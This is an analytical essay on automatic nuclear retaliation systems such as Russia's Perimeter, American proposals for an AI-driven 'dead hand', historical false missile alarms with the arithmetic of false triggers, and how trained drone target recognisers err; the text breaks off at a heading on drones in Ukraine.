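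Even if the Perimeter officers may refuse to launch, they could do little to check whether the attack was real. They would be underground, cut off from their commanders, with readings from the same sensors that had set off the process. The Patriot crew in Kuwait had a similar problem, since they could not see the Tornado and had to rely on the system's label for it.

It is also unclear whether the officers in the bunker would refuse to launch. Beudot quotes Hoffman as judging that well-drilled officers would "naturally push the button" once the checklist was complete. Yarynich hoped they might see no point in launching if half the globe was already gone. But when Thompson asked him what he would do, alone in the bunker, he answered that he could not say.

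### Perimeter today

Russia appears to have kept the system. In 2009 Yarynich said that engineers were continuously upgrading it. Thompson told ABC News, in *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, that it was still in place but on lower alert. Podvig, whom Thompson also quotes, called it "just another cog in the machine". The commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that it was operational. Viktor Yesin, who held a senior post in those forces in the 1990s, later said it was improved and functioning, though Peck notes in *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon* that he didn't explain what he meant by either word.

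Other official remarks are less specific. In November 2020, The Moscow Times (2020) reported that President Vladimir Putin had urged officials to keep upgrading Russia's nuclear command and control, which includes far more than Perimeter. In 2025, former president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to "Dead Hand" during a public quarrel with Donald Trump, who then said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to new positions. Medvedev's remark shows that Russian politicians find the name useful as a threat, but not how the equipment works now.

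It is reasonable to conclude that Perimeter exists and that Russia maintains it. Its current sensors, time limits and crew instructions are secret, and any of them may have changed since Yarynich worked on it. New crew instructions could make a semi-automatic system automatic, or the reverse, without any visible change to the rockets.

### Waiting for detonations instead of launching on warning

Launch on warning means launching after sensors report an attack but before its warheads arrive. Russia uses ground radars and satellites to detect an attack, as Podvig explains in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002). The leadership has to decide whether to launch based on their reports, which may be false.

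A missile from another continent takes about 30 minutes to arrive. In late 1983 the United States began stationing Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which Soviet planners expected to arrive much sooner. Hoffman gives the flight time to Moscow as six to ten minutes, and Thompson puts the Soviet estimate at 10 to 15.

Perimeter waits for nuclear explosions, which are far easier to confirm than a distant launch. A faulty satellite like the one that raised a false alarm in the Soviet Union in 1983 could not satisfy condition *D*. But waiting means that the enemy's warheads land first. They may kill the leaders and a great many other people, and destroy many of the missiles in silos, so that only the surviving weapons can be used to retaliate.

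Russia had Perimeter in addition to the option of launching on warning. Blair complained in 1993 that thousands of Russian warheads were still ready for immediate launch. Perimeter is the more cautious option, but it helps only if the leaders choose to wait.

### The American rockets needed a human order

The United States had command rockets first. Its Emergency Rocket Communications System entered service in 1963. The system carried a radio transmitter on top of a small rocket, and later on modified Minuteman II missiles. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger* explains that the rocket would have flown over the missile fields and broadcast a launch code, much as Perimeter's do. The Air Force retired the system after President George H. W. Bush ended the standing nuclear alert in 1991.

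The hardware was similar, but the American rockets had no automatic trigger, so someone with authority had to decide to use them. According to Thompson, the United States also had seismic and radiation sensors for detecting nuclear explosions. It therefore had every component of an automatic retaliation system, but it never connected the sensors to the rockets because it feared an accident.

Today's Minuteman III bases use a procedure that partly resembles a dead hand. Every six hours, the launch crews must respond to a prompt. If they don't respond within ten minutes, the missiles begin to accept launch commands from an airborne command post. This changes who can give the order, but a person must still send a valid code to launch the missiles.

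From 1961 to 1990, the United States relied on people for what Perimeter was designed to do. It always had a command plane in the air, with a crew that could order retaliation if the command centres on the ground were destroyed. The Soviet Union planned something similar. A Russian account on the blog Russian Defense Policy describes Perimeter as one part of a larger system called "Link", which also included airborne command posts for the head of state, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.

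Blair thought the American arrangement was close enough to count as a doomsday machine, with "less technical gadgetry but more distribution of launching authority". From the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, he wrote, American commanders had advance authority to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders (condition *L*) and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil (condition *D*). Unlike a relay, which can only pass on a signal, an airborne general can ask other units what they have seen and question a reply that makes no sense. Blair still wanted this advance authority revoked, because the more officers hold it, the more of them can misuse it or make a mistake.

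### North Korea's promise of an automatic strike

In September 2022 North Korea adopted a law on its nuclear forces. Under Article 3, if an attack by hostile forces endangers the command system for the nuclear forces, a nuclear strike "shall be launched automatically and immediately".

This condition is broader than Perimeter's because it doesn't require a nuclear explosion. A conventional missile attack on a headquarters, or perhaps a cyberattack, could satisfy it. It is also vague. No sensor measures whether a command system is "in danger", so a person probably has to judge that it is. "Automatically" may just mean officers have standing orders to carry out a prepared plan without waiting for permission, which would make the arrangement closer to American advance authority than to Perimeter.

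The law therefore does not show that North Korea has an automatic launch system. Bruce Bechtol, an expert on the North Korean military, said he had seen no sign of one, according to Political Bytes' *Russia's Automatic Nuclear Launch System Draws Scrutiny* (2026).

The same Political Bytes article claims that North Korea amended its constitution in March 2026 to require automatic nuclear retaliation if a foreign attacker kills its leader, Kim Jong Un. This claim is unconfirmed, and the article is poor evidence for it. Political Bytes describes itself as an "AI-Powered Newsroom", and the text it quotes as the amendment is Article 3 of North Korea's nuclear law, in wording that dates from 2022. The article also gives two different years for Perimeter's first activation.

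North Korea published its threat of automatic retaliation, whereas the Soviet Union built a system and kept it secret. The difference is important because the main argument for automatic retaliation is that it deters an attack, and it can only deter an adversary who knows about it.

### The argument from commitment

If a surprise attack has already destroyed most of a country, firing back will not save anyone, so the survivors may decide against it. An enemy who expects them not to fire back might think it safe to attack.

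The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), explained how people can make a threat more believable by making themselves unable to back down. In the same year Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, imagined the extreme case, without recommending it: a computer that would detonate enough bombs to destroy the Earth if anyone attacked the United States, and that nobody could stop. Air Force Magazine's *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014) explains that he used the machine to ridicule the prevailing idea that any nuclear war would be instant, total and unstoppable.

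Applied to a system like Perimeter, the argument has four premises:

1. Human survivors might not retaliate.
2. The system would retaliate regardless.
3. The enemy knows this and believes it.
4. An enemy who expects retaliation will not attack.

The first premise is plausible, but an attacker can't count on it. Let *G* be what the attacker would gain if nobody retaliated, *C* the cost of suffering retaliation, and *r* the probability that the attacker gives to retaliation. An attack is worthwhile on average only if

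(1 − *r*) × *G* > *r* × *C*, or equivalently *r* < *G* ÷ (*G* + *C*)

If losing their own cities would be 99 times as bad for the attackers as winning would be good, the attack stops being worthwhile once the probability of retaliation, *r*, reaches 1%. Few attackers could be 99% sure that every submarine captain and bunker crew would hold back. Real leaders don't calculate like this, and a desperate one may see little to lose, but the threat of retaliation would be enough to deter most of them without the added certainty of automation.

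Perimeter poses a particular problem for premise 2. If the bunker crew may refuse to launch, the system doesn't bind anyone to retaliate. Yarynich rightly defended the crew as a safeguard against a mistaken launch, but their freedom to refuse also weakens the commitment to retaliate. Removing them would make the threat firmer, but would leave no one to stop an error.

Secrecy defeats premise 3, because a hidden machine doesn't change the attacker's estimate of *r*. This is the joke at the end of Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964). The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, which Yarynich thought was utterly stupid. George Shultz, the US secretary of state for most of the 1980s, told Thompson that he had never heard of it, and the chief Soviet arms negotiator said that his own military had not told him about it.

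It was also dangerous. In 1980 President Jimmy Carter signed a directive that made the Soviet leadership a nuclear target, and his officials leaked this to Moscow as a warning. American planners did not know that, with Perimeter switched on, killing those leaders would help to satisfy the conditions for retaliation, even though it might once have looked like a way to prevent retaliation.

The last premise covers only enemies who decide to attack. Deterrence cannot prevent a launch that nobody intended, such as one caused by a technical fault or a rogue officer. In those cases an automatic response would make the disaster much worse.

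### Surviving the loss of the leadership

A second argument is that a system that works without leaders keeps retaliation possible if they are dead or cut off from their forces. Even leaders who are determined to fire back can't do so in that situation, which is what the Soviet leadership feared from the Pershing II.

But a country can retaliate in other ways after losing its leaders. *Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019) lists mobile command posts, backup communications, and sealed letters that tell submarine captains what to do if their government is gone. Submarines at sea are hard to find, and The War Zone describes the American submarine fleet as the core of the country's ability to strike back.

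These alternatives also have drawbacks. Officers need either advance authority or sealed orders, and both create some risk of an unauthorised launch. The Soviet Union may also have had more reason to worry than the United States, since it relied heavily on land-based missiles and kept tighter central control over its officers. Still, a country's ability to retaliate can survive an attack without automating the decision, as long as someone with the authority to launch is alive and able to communicate.

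### Relieving the pressure to launch early

Yarynich gave a different defence of Perimeter, telling Thompson that its purpose was "to avoid a tragic mistake". If Soviet radar picked up something that might be an attack or a flock of geese, leaders without Perimeter would have a few minutes to launch or risk losing the ability to retaliate. With Perimeter, they could switch the system on and wait, because nothing would happen if the signal was false and somebody would still fire back if it was real. Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, said the aim was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists" in Moscow.

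The objection about secrecy does not apply to this argument, because only the country's own leaders have to know about the system for it to calm them. Thompson thinks this is the main reason the Soviet Union never announced the system. Hoffman found no proof of the reason, but suspects that Soviet officials feared the Americans would target the system if they learned of it.

It is unclear whether leaders would actually wait. They could lose most of their silo-based missiles if they did, so generals who wanted to save those missiles would still have a reason to press for an early launch. The leaders would also have to trust a system that nobody had used in a war. No leader is publicly known to have switched Perimeter on in a real crisis and then held back because of it, so the claim that it would help leaders wait rests on what people involved with the Soviet programme said about its purpose.

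In peacetime, condition *A* is false, so the sensors can't cause a launch. Once someone activates the system, errors in the remaining conditions become much more dangerous, and this happens in a crisis, when forces are on alert and communications are most likely to fail. Blair could not quantify the risk of an accidental launch, but he was confident that it rose in a crisis. Perimeter may therefore make a leader less likely to react to a false warning while adding a risk that the system itself malfunctions. Outsiders can't tell which effect is larger because they don't know how reliable the sensors are or how the leaders would have behaved without the system.

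### Proposals for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, suggested in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that the United States might need an automatic system of its own because new Russian and Chinese weapons were leaving a president too little time to respond. A Soviet bomber took hours to reach the United States and an intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes, but a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch.

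Lowther and McGiffin considered four options. The United States could build forces that would survive a first strike, attack first when intelligence showed that an enemy was about to, or place missiles close to its rivals to put them under the same pressure and get them to negotiate. The fourth option was a system based on AI. The president would decide in advance how to answer various attacks, and the system would detect an attack, choose one of the approved responses and direct it. Lowther and McGiffin conceded that AI had failed often, and said that whichever option the country chose, their main concern was the shrinking time to respond to an attack.

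O'Brien replied a month later that decision time was not shrinking much. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is harder to track than an ordinary intercontinental missile, but it is slower over long distances, so it gives leaders more warning. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo can threaten ports, but not the strategic headquarters in Nebraska. Cruise missiles launched from submarines near Washington have been a real danger for decades. He suggested that the next presidential aircraft could be equipped to refuel in flight if the goal is longer decision time.

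O'Brien's second objection was that the system would have to work with false or missing data when it mattered most, because an enemy would try to deceive American sensors before a war and destroy them during it. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned the success of AI at the board game Go, but O'Brien pointed out that Go players always know where the pieces are. He also objected on principle that nobody can hold a computer accountable for a decision about nuclear retaliation.

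Lowther and McGiffin gave more detail in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks in 2024. Soon after an election, the president would review possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. The system would have two modes. In manual mode, it would speed up the analysis of warning data and show the president the response closest to the one chosen earlier. In automatic mode, it would match the incoming attack to the closest scenario and authorise the response itself. A president could switch to automatic mode in a crisis and tell the enemy, which would avoid the Soviet mistake of keeping the system secret.

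The system would combine learned and written parts. Trained algorithms might decide whether an infrared signal came from a missile, while the scenarios and responses would be fixed. Several algorithms of different design would have to agree at each step, and a person would step in if they disagreed. This is a sensible precaution, but agreement is weak evidence if the algorithms make the same errors, as the Patriot batteries did with the F/A-18. No one has data from a real nuclear attack on the United States, so the algorithms would all have to learn from tests, simulations and other countries' launches, and they might all be wrong about the same unfamiliar event.

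The 2024 article in War on the Rocks says that this design avoids giving AI the authority to decide, which is true of manual mode. In automatic mode, the president has chosen the responses, but software decides whether an attack is under way and which scenario is closest to it. Some scenario will always be the closest, even when the real event looks like none of them.

The comparison with Perimeter is also misleading. According to the 2024 article, a loss of contact with the leadership leads to the launch of Perimeter's command rockets. It leaves out both the check for nuclear explosions and the duty officers. Those two features separate Perimeter from what Lowther and McGiffin propose:

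| Arrangement | Evidence needed before launch | Human decision after that evidence arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Launch on warning | Sensors report incoming missiles | The national leadership decides |
| Perimeter, as Yarynich and Hoffman describe it | Nuclear explosions and lost contact | Bunker officers decide |
| Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode | Sensors report incoming missiles | None, unless the algorithms disagree |

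Their automatic mode would act on the weaker evidence used in launch on warning, without the leader who now has to judge it. It would also lose the benefit Yarynich claimed for Perimeter, because it would respond before anyone could wait to see whether the missiles were real.

Manual mode is easier to defend. Lowther and McGiffin note that presidents don't take part in regular nuclear exercises and might have less than ten minutes to make a choice they have never practised. Rehearsing the decision and thinking through the options in advance would help, and neither requires a system that can launch by itself.

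## False alarms and automatic triggers

The automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin propose would authorise a nuclear strike on warning data alone, so its safety would depend on how often that data is wrong. False alarms in the United States in 1979 and 1980, the Soviet Union in 1983 and Russia in 1995 give some idea of how often that happens.

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Senators Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes the American system of the time. Infrared satellites looked for the heat of a rocket motor, and ground radars tracked the missile. Computers at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command in Colorado, analysed the data and sent the results to three other command posts: the Pentagon, its backup, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles.

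When something looked suspicious, duty officers at the four posts held a missile display conference. If they could not rule out a threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, and a missile attack conference would have brought in the president. In 1979 officers held 78 display conferences about possible threats to North America, and in the first half of 1980 they held 69. Only four threat assessment conferences followed, and nobody had ever called a missile attack conference.

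### November 1979: test data in the live system

On 9 November 1979, screens at all four command posts showed a large Soviet attack. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, the pattern matched an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. At least ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, though the president was not aboard.

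Data simulating an attack had entered NORAD's live computers. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) reports that the data came from software NORAD was using to test its computers, and that nobody could explain how it reached the live display. For this reason, it calls the popular account that someone loaded a training tape by mistake a distortion. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported after four months of investigation that his staff could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

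The alarm is usually said to have lasted about six minutes, though Hart and Goldwater's report gives no duration. It was judged false because the satellites and radars themselves had reported no launches. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but the request failed for lack of funds. After the alarm it got a separate test facility, which cost $16 million according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (GAO, 1981).

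### June 1980: a faulty chip

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, Strategic Air Command's (SAC's) display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. The count soon jumped to 200, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from the defence secretary to President Carter. Six minutes after the first false display, SAC's screens showed 2,020 missiles. The Pentagon's display later showed 220 intercontinental missiles as having already landed.

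The fault was in how NORAD checked its communication lines. It constantly sent the other command posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and showed nothing unusual.

Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts recognised the data as false within minutes. The sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and different posts saw different numbers. Closing the threat assessment conference still took 32 minutes. NORAD then added an automatic check for the same error, but the check did not stop the error when it recurred on 6 June, and SAC's second alert lasted 17 minutes.

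SAC was already following a kind of fixed rule, because its duty officer had orders to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. On both days, crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines because of a line-test message. The rule was tolerable because the crews could switch the engines off again. SAC later told the duty officer to compare NORAD's data with the sensors' data, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers.

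The Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference partly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But calling it also led Pacific Command to prepare its airborne command post for launch, and the plane took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack. As in Hawley's account of the F/A-18, two sensible procedures together produced a result nobody wanted.

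A false alarm in either November 1979 or June 1980 woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. His military assistant first reported 250 missiles, then 2,200, and called back to say the alarm was false a minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone the president. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979, while Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. The hour, about 3 a.m., fits June 1980 better, as does the figure of 2,200, which contains only twos and zeros.

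### September 1983: sunlight on clouds

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported that the United States had launched an intercontinental missile, and then four more. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had lined up with the satellites' orbits, and the system misidentified the reflections as burning rocket motors.

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellites' command centre near Moscow, had to assess such warnings and pass them on. He decided within minutes that this one was false. He had learned to expect far more than five missiles in a first strike, and he did not fully trust the satellite system, which was new. Ground radars had also picked up nothing, although this was weak evidence at first because they could not detect missiles beyond the horizon. He became certain only when the half-hour flight time had passed and no missile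 had arrived.

Petrov certainly made a nuclear war less likely, and he is often credited with preventing one. But he had no authority to launch anything. If he had reported the alarm as a real attack, the Soviet leadership would still have had to decide what to do, and nobody knows what it would have decided.

### January 1995: a real rocket

On 25 January 1995, Russian radars detected a rocket rising off the coast of Norway. It carried instruments for studying the northern lights, but on radar it resembled a Trident missile launched from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch in advance, though the notice apparently never reached the radar crews.

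The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) know of no other case in which a false warning led an American or Russian leader to consider an immediate nuclear response. By the usual account, the alarm ended after about eight minutes, when further tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. The physicist Theodore Postol, quoted by the Institute for Public Accuracy, notes that relations between Moscow and Washington were calm at the time and thinks the same mistake in a tense period would be far more dangerous.

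### What a fixed launch rule would have done

Whether an automatic system would have fired depends on what its rule checks. The table applies three simple rules to the four alarms. The first launches when a command post's display shows an attack, the second launches when either satellites or radars report an attack, and the third, the strictest, launches only when both do.

| Alarm | Display shows an attack | Satellites or radars report one | Both report one |
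|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | Fires | Depends on where the rule gets its data | Depends on where the rule gets its data |
| June 1980 | Fires | Does not fire | Does not fire |
| September 1983 | Fires | Fires | Does not fire |
| January 1995 | Fires, unless it waits for the rocket's course | Fires, unless it waits for the rocket's course | Could fire if a satellite also saw the rocket |

In 1979, a rule connected directly to the satellites and radars would have received no report of an attack. A rule running inside NORAD's computers might have received simulated reports from both, since a realistic test would include them. In that case, it would have fired even under the strictest condition.

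The Norwegian rocket poses a different problem, because the radars had detected a real launch. A satellite watching the same area would have detected the rocket's motor, so requiring radar and satellite to agree would not have helped. The rule would also have needed a condition about where the rocket was going.

Engineers could also encode part of Petrov's reasoning, for example as a rule that ignores any attack with fewer than 50 missiles. This would have prevented a launch in 1983 and 1995. It would not have prevented one in 1979, when the screens showed a massive attack, or in June 1980 once the count reached 200. An enemy who learned of the threshold could send 49 missiles at the capital. None of the four false alarms would have triggered Perimeter's rule, because it requires nuclear explosions.

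The alert level chosen as the trigger greatly affects how often a false alarm would cause a launch. If the United States had tied a launch to its threat assessment conferences, it would have launched four times between October 1979 and June 1980, in response to a falling rocket body, the test data, a Soviet training exercise and the faulty chip. It would never have launched if the trigger had been a missile attack conference, but people decide whether to call those.

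Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had been nowhere near nuclear war in June 1980, because trained people had judged the data at every step. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whose work the National Security Archive summarises, is less reassured. He thinks officers might have sent the bombers into the air, or done something worse, if the alarm had come during a crisis or while the Soviet Union was testing missiles. The 1980 alarm was also unusually easy to reject, because its numbers made no sense.

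### How a small error rate adds up

Suppose that an automatic system triggers by mistake at an average rate of *r* times a year, and that the rate stays constant. The chance of at least one false trigger in *T* years is

1 − exp(−*rT*)

With *r* = 0.01, or one false trigger a century on average, and *T* = 40 years, the chance of at least one false trigger is 1 − exp(−0.4), or about 33%. Keeping that chance below 1% over the same period would require an average rate of no more than about one false trigger in 4,000 years. These figures, like the others in this part and the next two, are illustrative and do not describe any real system.

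Requiring two sensors to agree appears to solve the problem. Say that a satellite network and a radar network each produce 10 false alarms a year, independently of each other, and that the system launches if both raise an alarm within 10 minutes. Ten minutes is about 0.000019 of a year. Either alarm can come first, which doubles the window, so the rate of false coincidences is about

2 × 10 × 10 × 0.000019 ≈ 0.004 a year

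That is one in roughly 260 years, compared with 10 a year for either sensor alone.

### When false alarms share a cause

The calculation fails if the same event can cause false alarms in both sensors. If just 1% of the satellites' 10 yearly false alarms have a cause that also sets off the radars, this adds 0.1 false triggers a year, about 26 times as many as chance coincidences produce. Over 40 years, the chance of at least one false trigger rises from about 14% to 98%. Shortening the window from 10 minutes to one would cut chance coincidences by 90% but would barely affect false triggers with a shared cause, because their two alarms tend to arrive close together.

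A single cause can defeat several safeguards together, which engineers call common-cause failure. Past false alarms show several ways this can happen. Test data can look like readings from every sensor at once, and a faulty part in the communication system can corrupt a message after the sensors have worked correctly. A real but harmless rocket can set off two sensors without either malfunctioning.

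A political crisis can also weaken the requirement that separate sources agree. The *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) by Barrett, Baum and Hostetler quotes Blair's account of how NORAD weighed evidence. NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and positive indications from any two were enough for a high-confidence warning. In a crisis, intelligence would probably already point towards an attack, so a single false alarm from a satellite or radar could be enough to produce that warning. NORAD was also prepared to count an unexplained sensor failure during a crisis as a sign of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it.

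At the illustrative rates, the two sensors would together produce 20 false alarms a year. A 30-day crisis would have an 81% chance of including at least one false alarm, but only about a 0.03% chance of including two independent false alarms that coincided. At NORAD, a high-confidence warning led only to a conference with the president. A launch rule with the same logic would be most likely to fire by mistake when the two countries were already close to war.

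### Missing a real attack

Stricter conditions also make it more likely that a system will fail to respond to a real attack. Assume that each sensor has a 95% chance of detecting one in time, and that their failures are independent:

| Condition for launch | False triggers a year, from chance alone | Real attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor reports an attack | 10 | 5% |
| Either of two sensors does | 20 | 0.25% |
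| Both sensors do | 0.004 | 9.75% |
| Any two of three sensors do | 0.011 | 0.7% |

Adding a third sensor and requiring any two to report an attack looks like the best compromise, but common causes would increase false triggers in this arrangement too. Failures to detect an attack may not be independent either. Hart and Goldwater warned that submarine-launched missiles could destroy many of the ground radars and command posts early in an attack, which might leave a system without the second report it requires.

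Waiting for a second type of sensor also leaves leaders less time to decide. In Barrett and colleagues' best-guess figures, American leaders facing intercontinental missiles would have about 20 minutes if they acted on one type of sensor, and 15 if they waited for a second. Russian leaders would have about 16 and 11 minutes. If a submarine fired from close to the coast, waiting would leave either country's leaders with practically no time.

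A mistaken launch could start a nuclear war that nobody intended, while a country that misses a warning may still be able to retaliate after the attack. This is a strong argument for accepting more missed warnings in exchange for fewer false triggers, at least for a country whose submarines would survive an attack.

### Published estimates of accidental war

Barrett and colleagues tried to estimate how often a false alarm would lead the United States or Russia to launch. Their model is a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must happen together to cause a disaster. In the model, false alarms occur at random, some reach the country's leader, and the leader sometimes decides to launch. The model draws a value for each unknown quantity from a range and repeats the calculation 10,000 times.

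The June 2013 preprint gives a median estimate of a 0.9% chance per year of a launch in response to a false alarm, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. If leaders would never believe a false alarm outside a crisis, the median falls to 0.3%. Over 40 years, the main estimate implies a 30% chance of such a launch, with a range from under 1% to about 94%. That range is too wide for a government to judge whether the risk is tolerable.

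The range is wide because there is little data. The false-alarm rates come from American data for 1977 to 1983, since NORAD stopped publishing them in the mid-1980s. Barrett and colleagues assume that these rates still hold and that Russia's system behaves much like the American one. They estimate the chance of a US-Russian crisis at between 0 and 6% a year. Their most likely value, 2%, is equivalent to one crisis in 50 years, counting only the Cuban Missile Crisis.

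The most important number, the chance that a leader would launch in response to a serious false alarm, is based on even less evidence. For calm periods, Barrett and colleagues start by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then update on a single case, Yeltsin's decision not to launch in 1995. This gives an average of one in three. They have no cases for a crisis, so the average stays at one in two. These values mostly reflect the starting assumption and provide very little evidence about how leaders behave.

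The historical record doesn't narrow the range much either. No such war happened in the 37 years from 1975 to 2012, but with 95% confidence this rules out only an annual probability above about 8%. Barrett and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the chance of a crisis, but their model also leaves out many ways a system could fail, which would make their estimate too low.

Other studies have not solved the problem. The engineer Martin Hellman put the risk of nuclear war from all causes at around 1% a year, using a simpler method that relies on some of the same history. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) extends the analysis to 14 interrelated scenarios, which differ partly in whether they involve false alarms and of what type. RAND has also used fault trees to trace three routes to inadvertent war, and notes that the United States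 does not appear to use any method consistently to assess the risk.

The 2013 model is more useful for comparing policies than for predicting a war, because an error in the assumed chance of a launch affects both sides of a comparison. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median risk would fall from 0.009 to 0.003 a year, since leaders would have more time to recognise a false alarm. The model assumes that leaders who must decide whether to launch have a one in three chance of doing so in calm periods and a one in two chance in a crisis. An automatic trigger that replaced them at the same point would always launch, which would roughly triple the average rate of mistaken launches in calm periods and double it in a crisis.

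## How learning-based systems choose targets and advise on launch

Some drones now flying in Ukraine carry software that developers trained on examples rather than programmed with handwritten rules. Researchers have also tested how language models, the trained systems behind chatbots, would advise a leader in a nuclear crisis.

### Training a target recogniser

Suppose an army wants a drone's camera to recognise military vehicles. People collect thousands of images, draw a box around each vehicle and label it "military" or "civilian". If they often label farm lorries as military, a model trained on these images will tend to make the same mistake.

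The model is usually a neural network, a long calculation containing millions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes the pixels of an image as input and produces a score between 0 and 1 for "military". The weights start out random, so the first scores mean nothing. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The network scores a batch of labelled images.
2. A formula called the loss measures how wrong each score was. A common choice is −ln(*s*), where *s* is the score the network gave to the correct label. If *s* is 0.9, the loss is 0.11. If *s* is 0.1, it is 2.3, so confident mistakes count most.
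3. The training software calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss.
4. It moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

After many thousands of training rounds, the network makes few errors on the images it was trained on. Engineers check it on images they kept out of training, and then usually freeze the weights. The finished file contains no line that defines a tank by its tracks or its gun.

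People still write the firing rule, including the threshold that an object's score must exceed.

### Choosing the threshold

Suppose a drone flies over 1,000 vehicles, using a recogniser with error rates invented here for illustration. With the threshold at 0.9, the recogniser detects 70% of the military vehicles and mistakes 1% of the civilian ones for military ones. With the threshold at 0.6, it detects 90% of the military vehicles but mistakes 5% of the civilian ones for military ones.

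| Military vehicles among the 1,000 | Threshold | Military vehicles detected | Civilian vehicles detected | Share of detections that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 | 70 | 9 | 11% |
| 100 | 0.6 | 90 | 45 | 33% |
| 10 | 0.9 | 7 | 10 | 59% |
| 10 | 0.6 | 9 | 50 | 85% |

When there are 100 military vehicles, lowering the threshold finds 20 more of them but also wrongly flags 36 more civilian vehicles. When there are only 10 military vehicles, most detections are false even at the higher threshold. This happens because the recogniser now scans 990 civilian vehicles and has few real targets to find, not because it has become worse at recognising vehicles.

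Rarity also changes what a score means. Say that engineers trained the model on equal numbers of military and civilian vehicles, and that 9 out of 10 vehicles scoring 0.9 in that collection really were military. That is odds of 9 to 1. If only one vehicle in 100 is military where the drone flies, the odds before looking are 1 to 99, and a score of 0.9 raises them to

9 × (1 ÷ 99) = 1 to 11

or a chance of about 8%. An operator who reads the score as "90% likely to be military" would be badly wrong, even though the model is working as its engineers intended.

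### Why a recogniser behaves unexpectedly

Distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the conditions of use. It can be a change in how common targets are or in how they look. A recogniser trained on summer photographs of intact vehicles may do badly when the same vehicles are covered in snow, burnt out or fitted with metal cages against drones. Its scores won't necessarily fall and reveal the problem, because a network produces a score for any image, even one unlike anything in its training data.

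Fixed rules have a similar weakness, as Patriot's clock error showed, but an engineer could have found that error by reading the code. A trained recogniser's assumptions come from thousands of pictures, so it is much harder to predict which new conditions will cause errors.

Reliance on accidental cues is a problem specific to training, which keeps whatever reduces the loss, whether or not it relates to the target. If most photographs of military vehicles come from muddy exercise grounds and most photographs of civilian ones from paved roads, mud becomes a useful sign of a military vehicle. The test images that engineers held back probably have the same pattern, so the recogniser passes. It may then give a high score to a tractor on a muddy farm track.

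An enemy can also deceive a recogniser by hiding real targets or by making worthless or harmless objects look like them. People fall for decoys too, but every copy of a model has the same weights, so a deception that works on one drone will probably work on the whole fleet.

Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, describes a weapon's user who is right by luck. A soldier in a tank sees on a data feed that civilians are walking past the target building. An enemy has faked the feed, but civilians happen to be there. The soldier's belief is true, but the soldier would have believed the same thing if the street had been empty. Devitt draws on the philosopher Robert Nozick's requirement that a belief should change when the facts do. A recogniser that relies on mud to identify tanks also fails this requirement, because its answers are right only while tanks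 happen to be on muddy ground.

### Frozen models, updates and online learning

A frozen model can surprise its users only when its input is new, and engineers can replay the same image later to see what score the model gave it.

Engineers may also retrain a model between missions, for example after an enemy adopts new camouflage. The new version is still frozen in flight, so its behaviour doesn't change during a mission. But retraining can alter any of the weights, so training the model to handle snow may also affect how it scores buses. Test results for the old version therefore don't automatically apply to the new one.

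Online learning continues during the mission, so two drones that left base with identical software could respond differently to the same lorry later that day. An enemy could also influence what the drones learn by choosing what to expose to their sensors.

Online learning makes little sense in a small attack drone. Training requires some signal of which answers were right, and nobody labels images during the flight. A drone that explodes on its first attack also can't learn from the result. The method makes more sense for systems that survive many engagements or share data with one another.

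Some tracking software is harder to classify because it may keep updating its stored picture of the vehicle it is following as the drone gets closer. These updates change how the software behaves in flight, but they only adjust its picture of one object and end with the mission.

### What drones in Ukraine do by themselves

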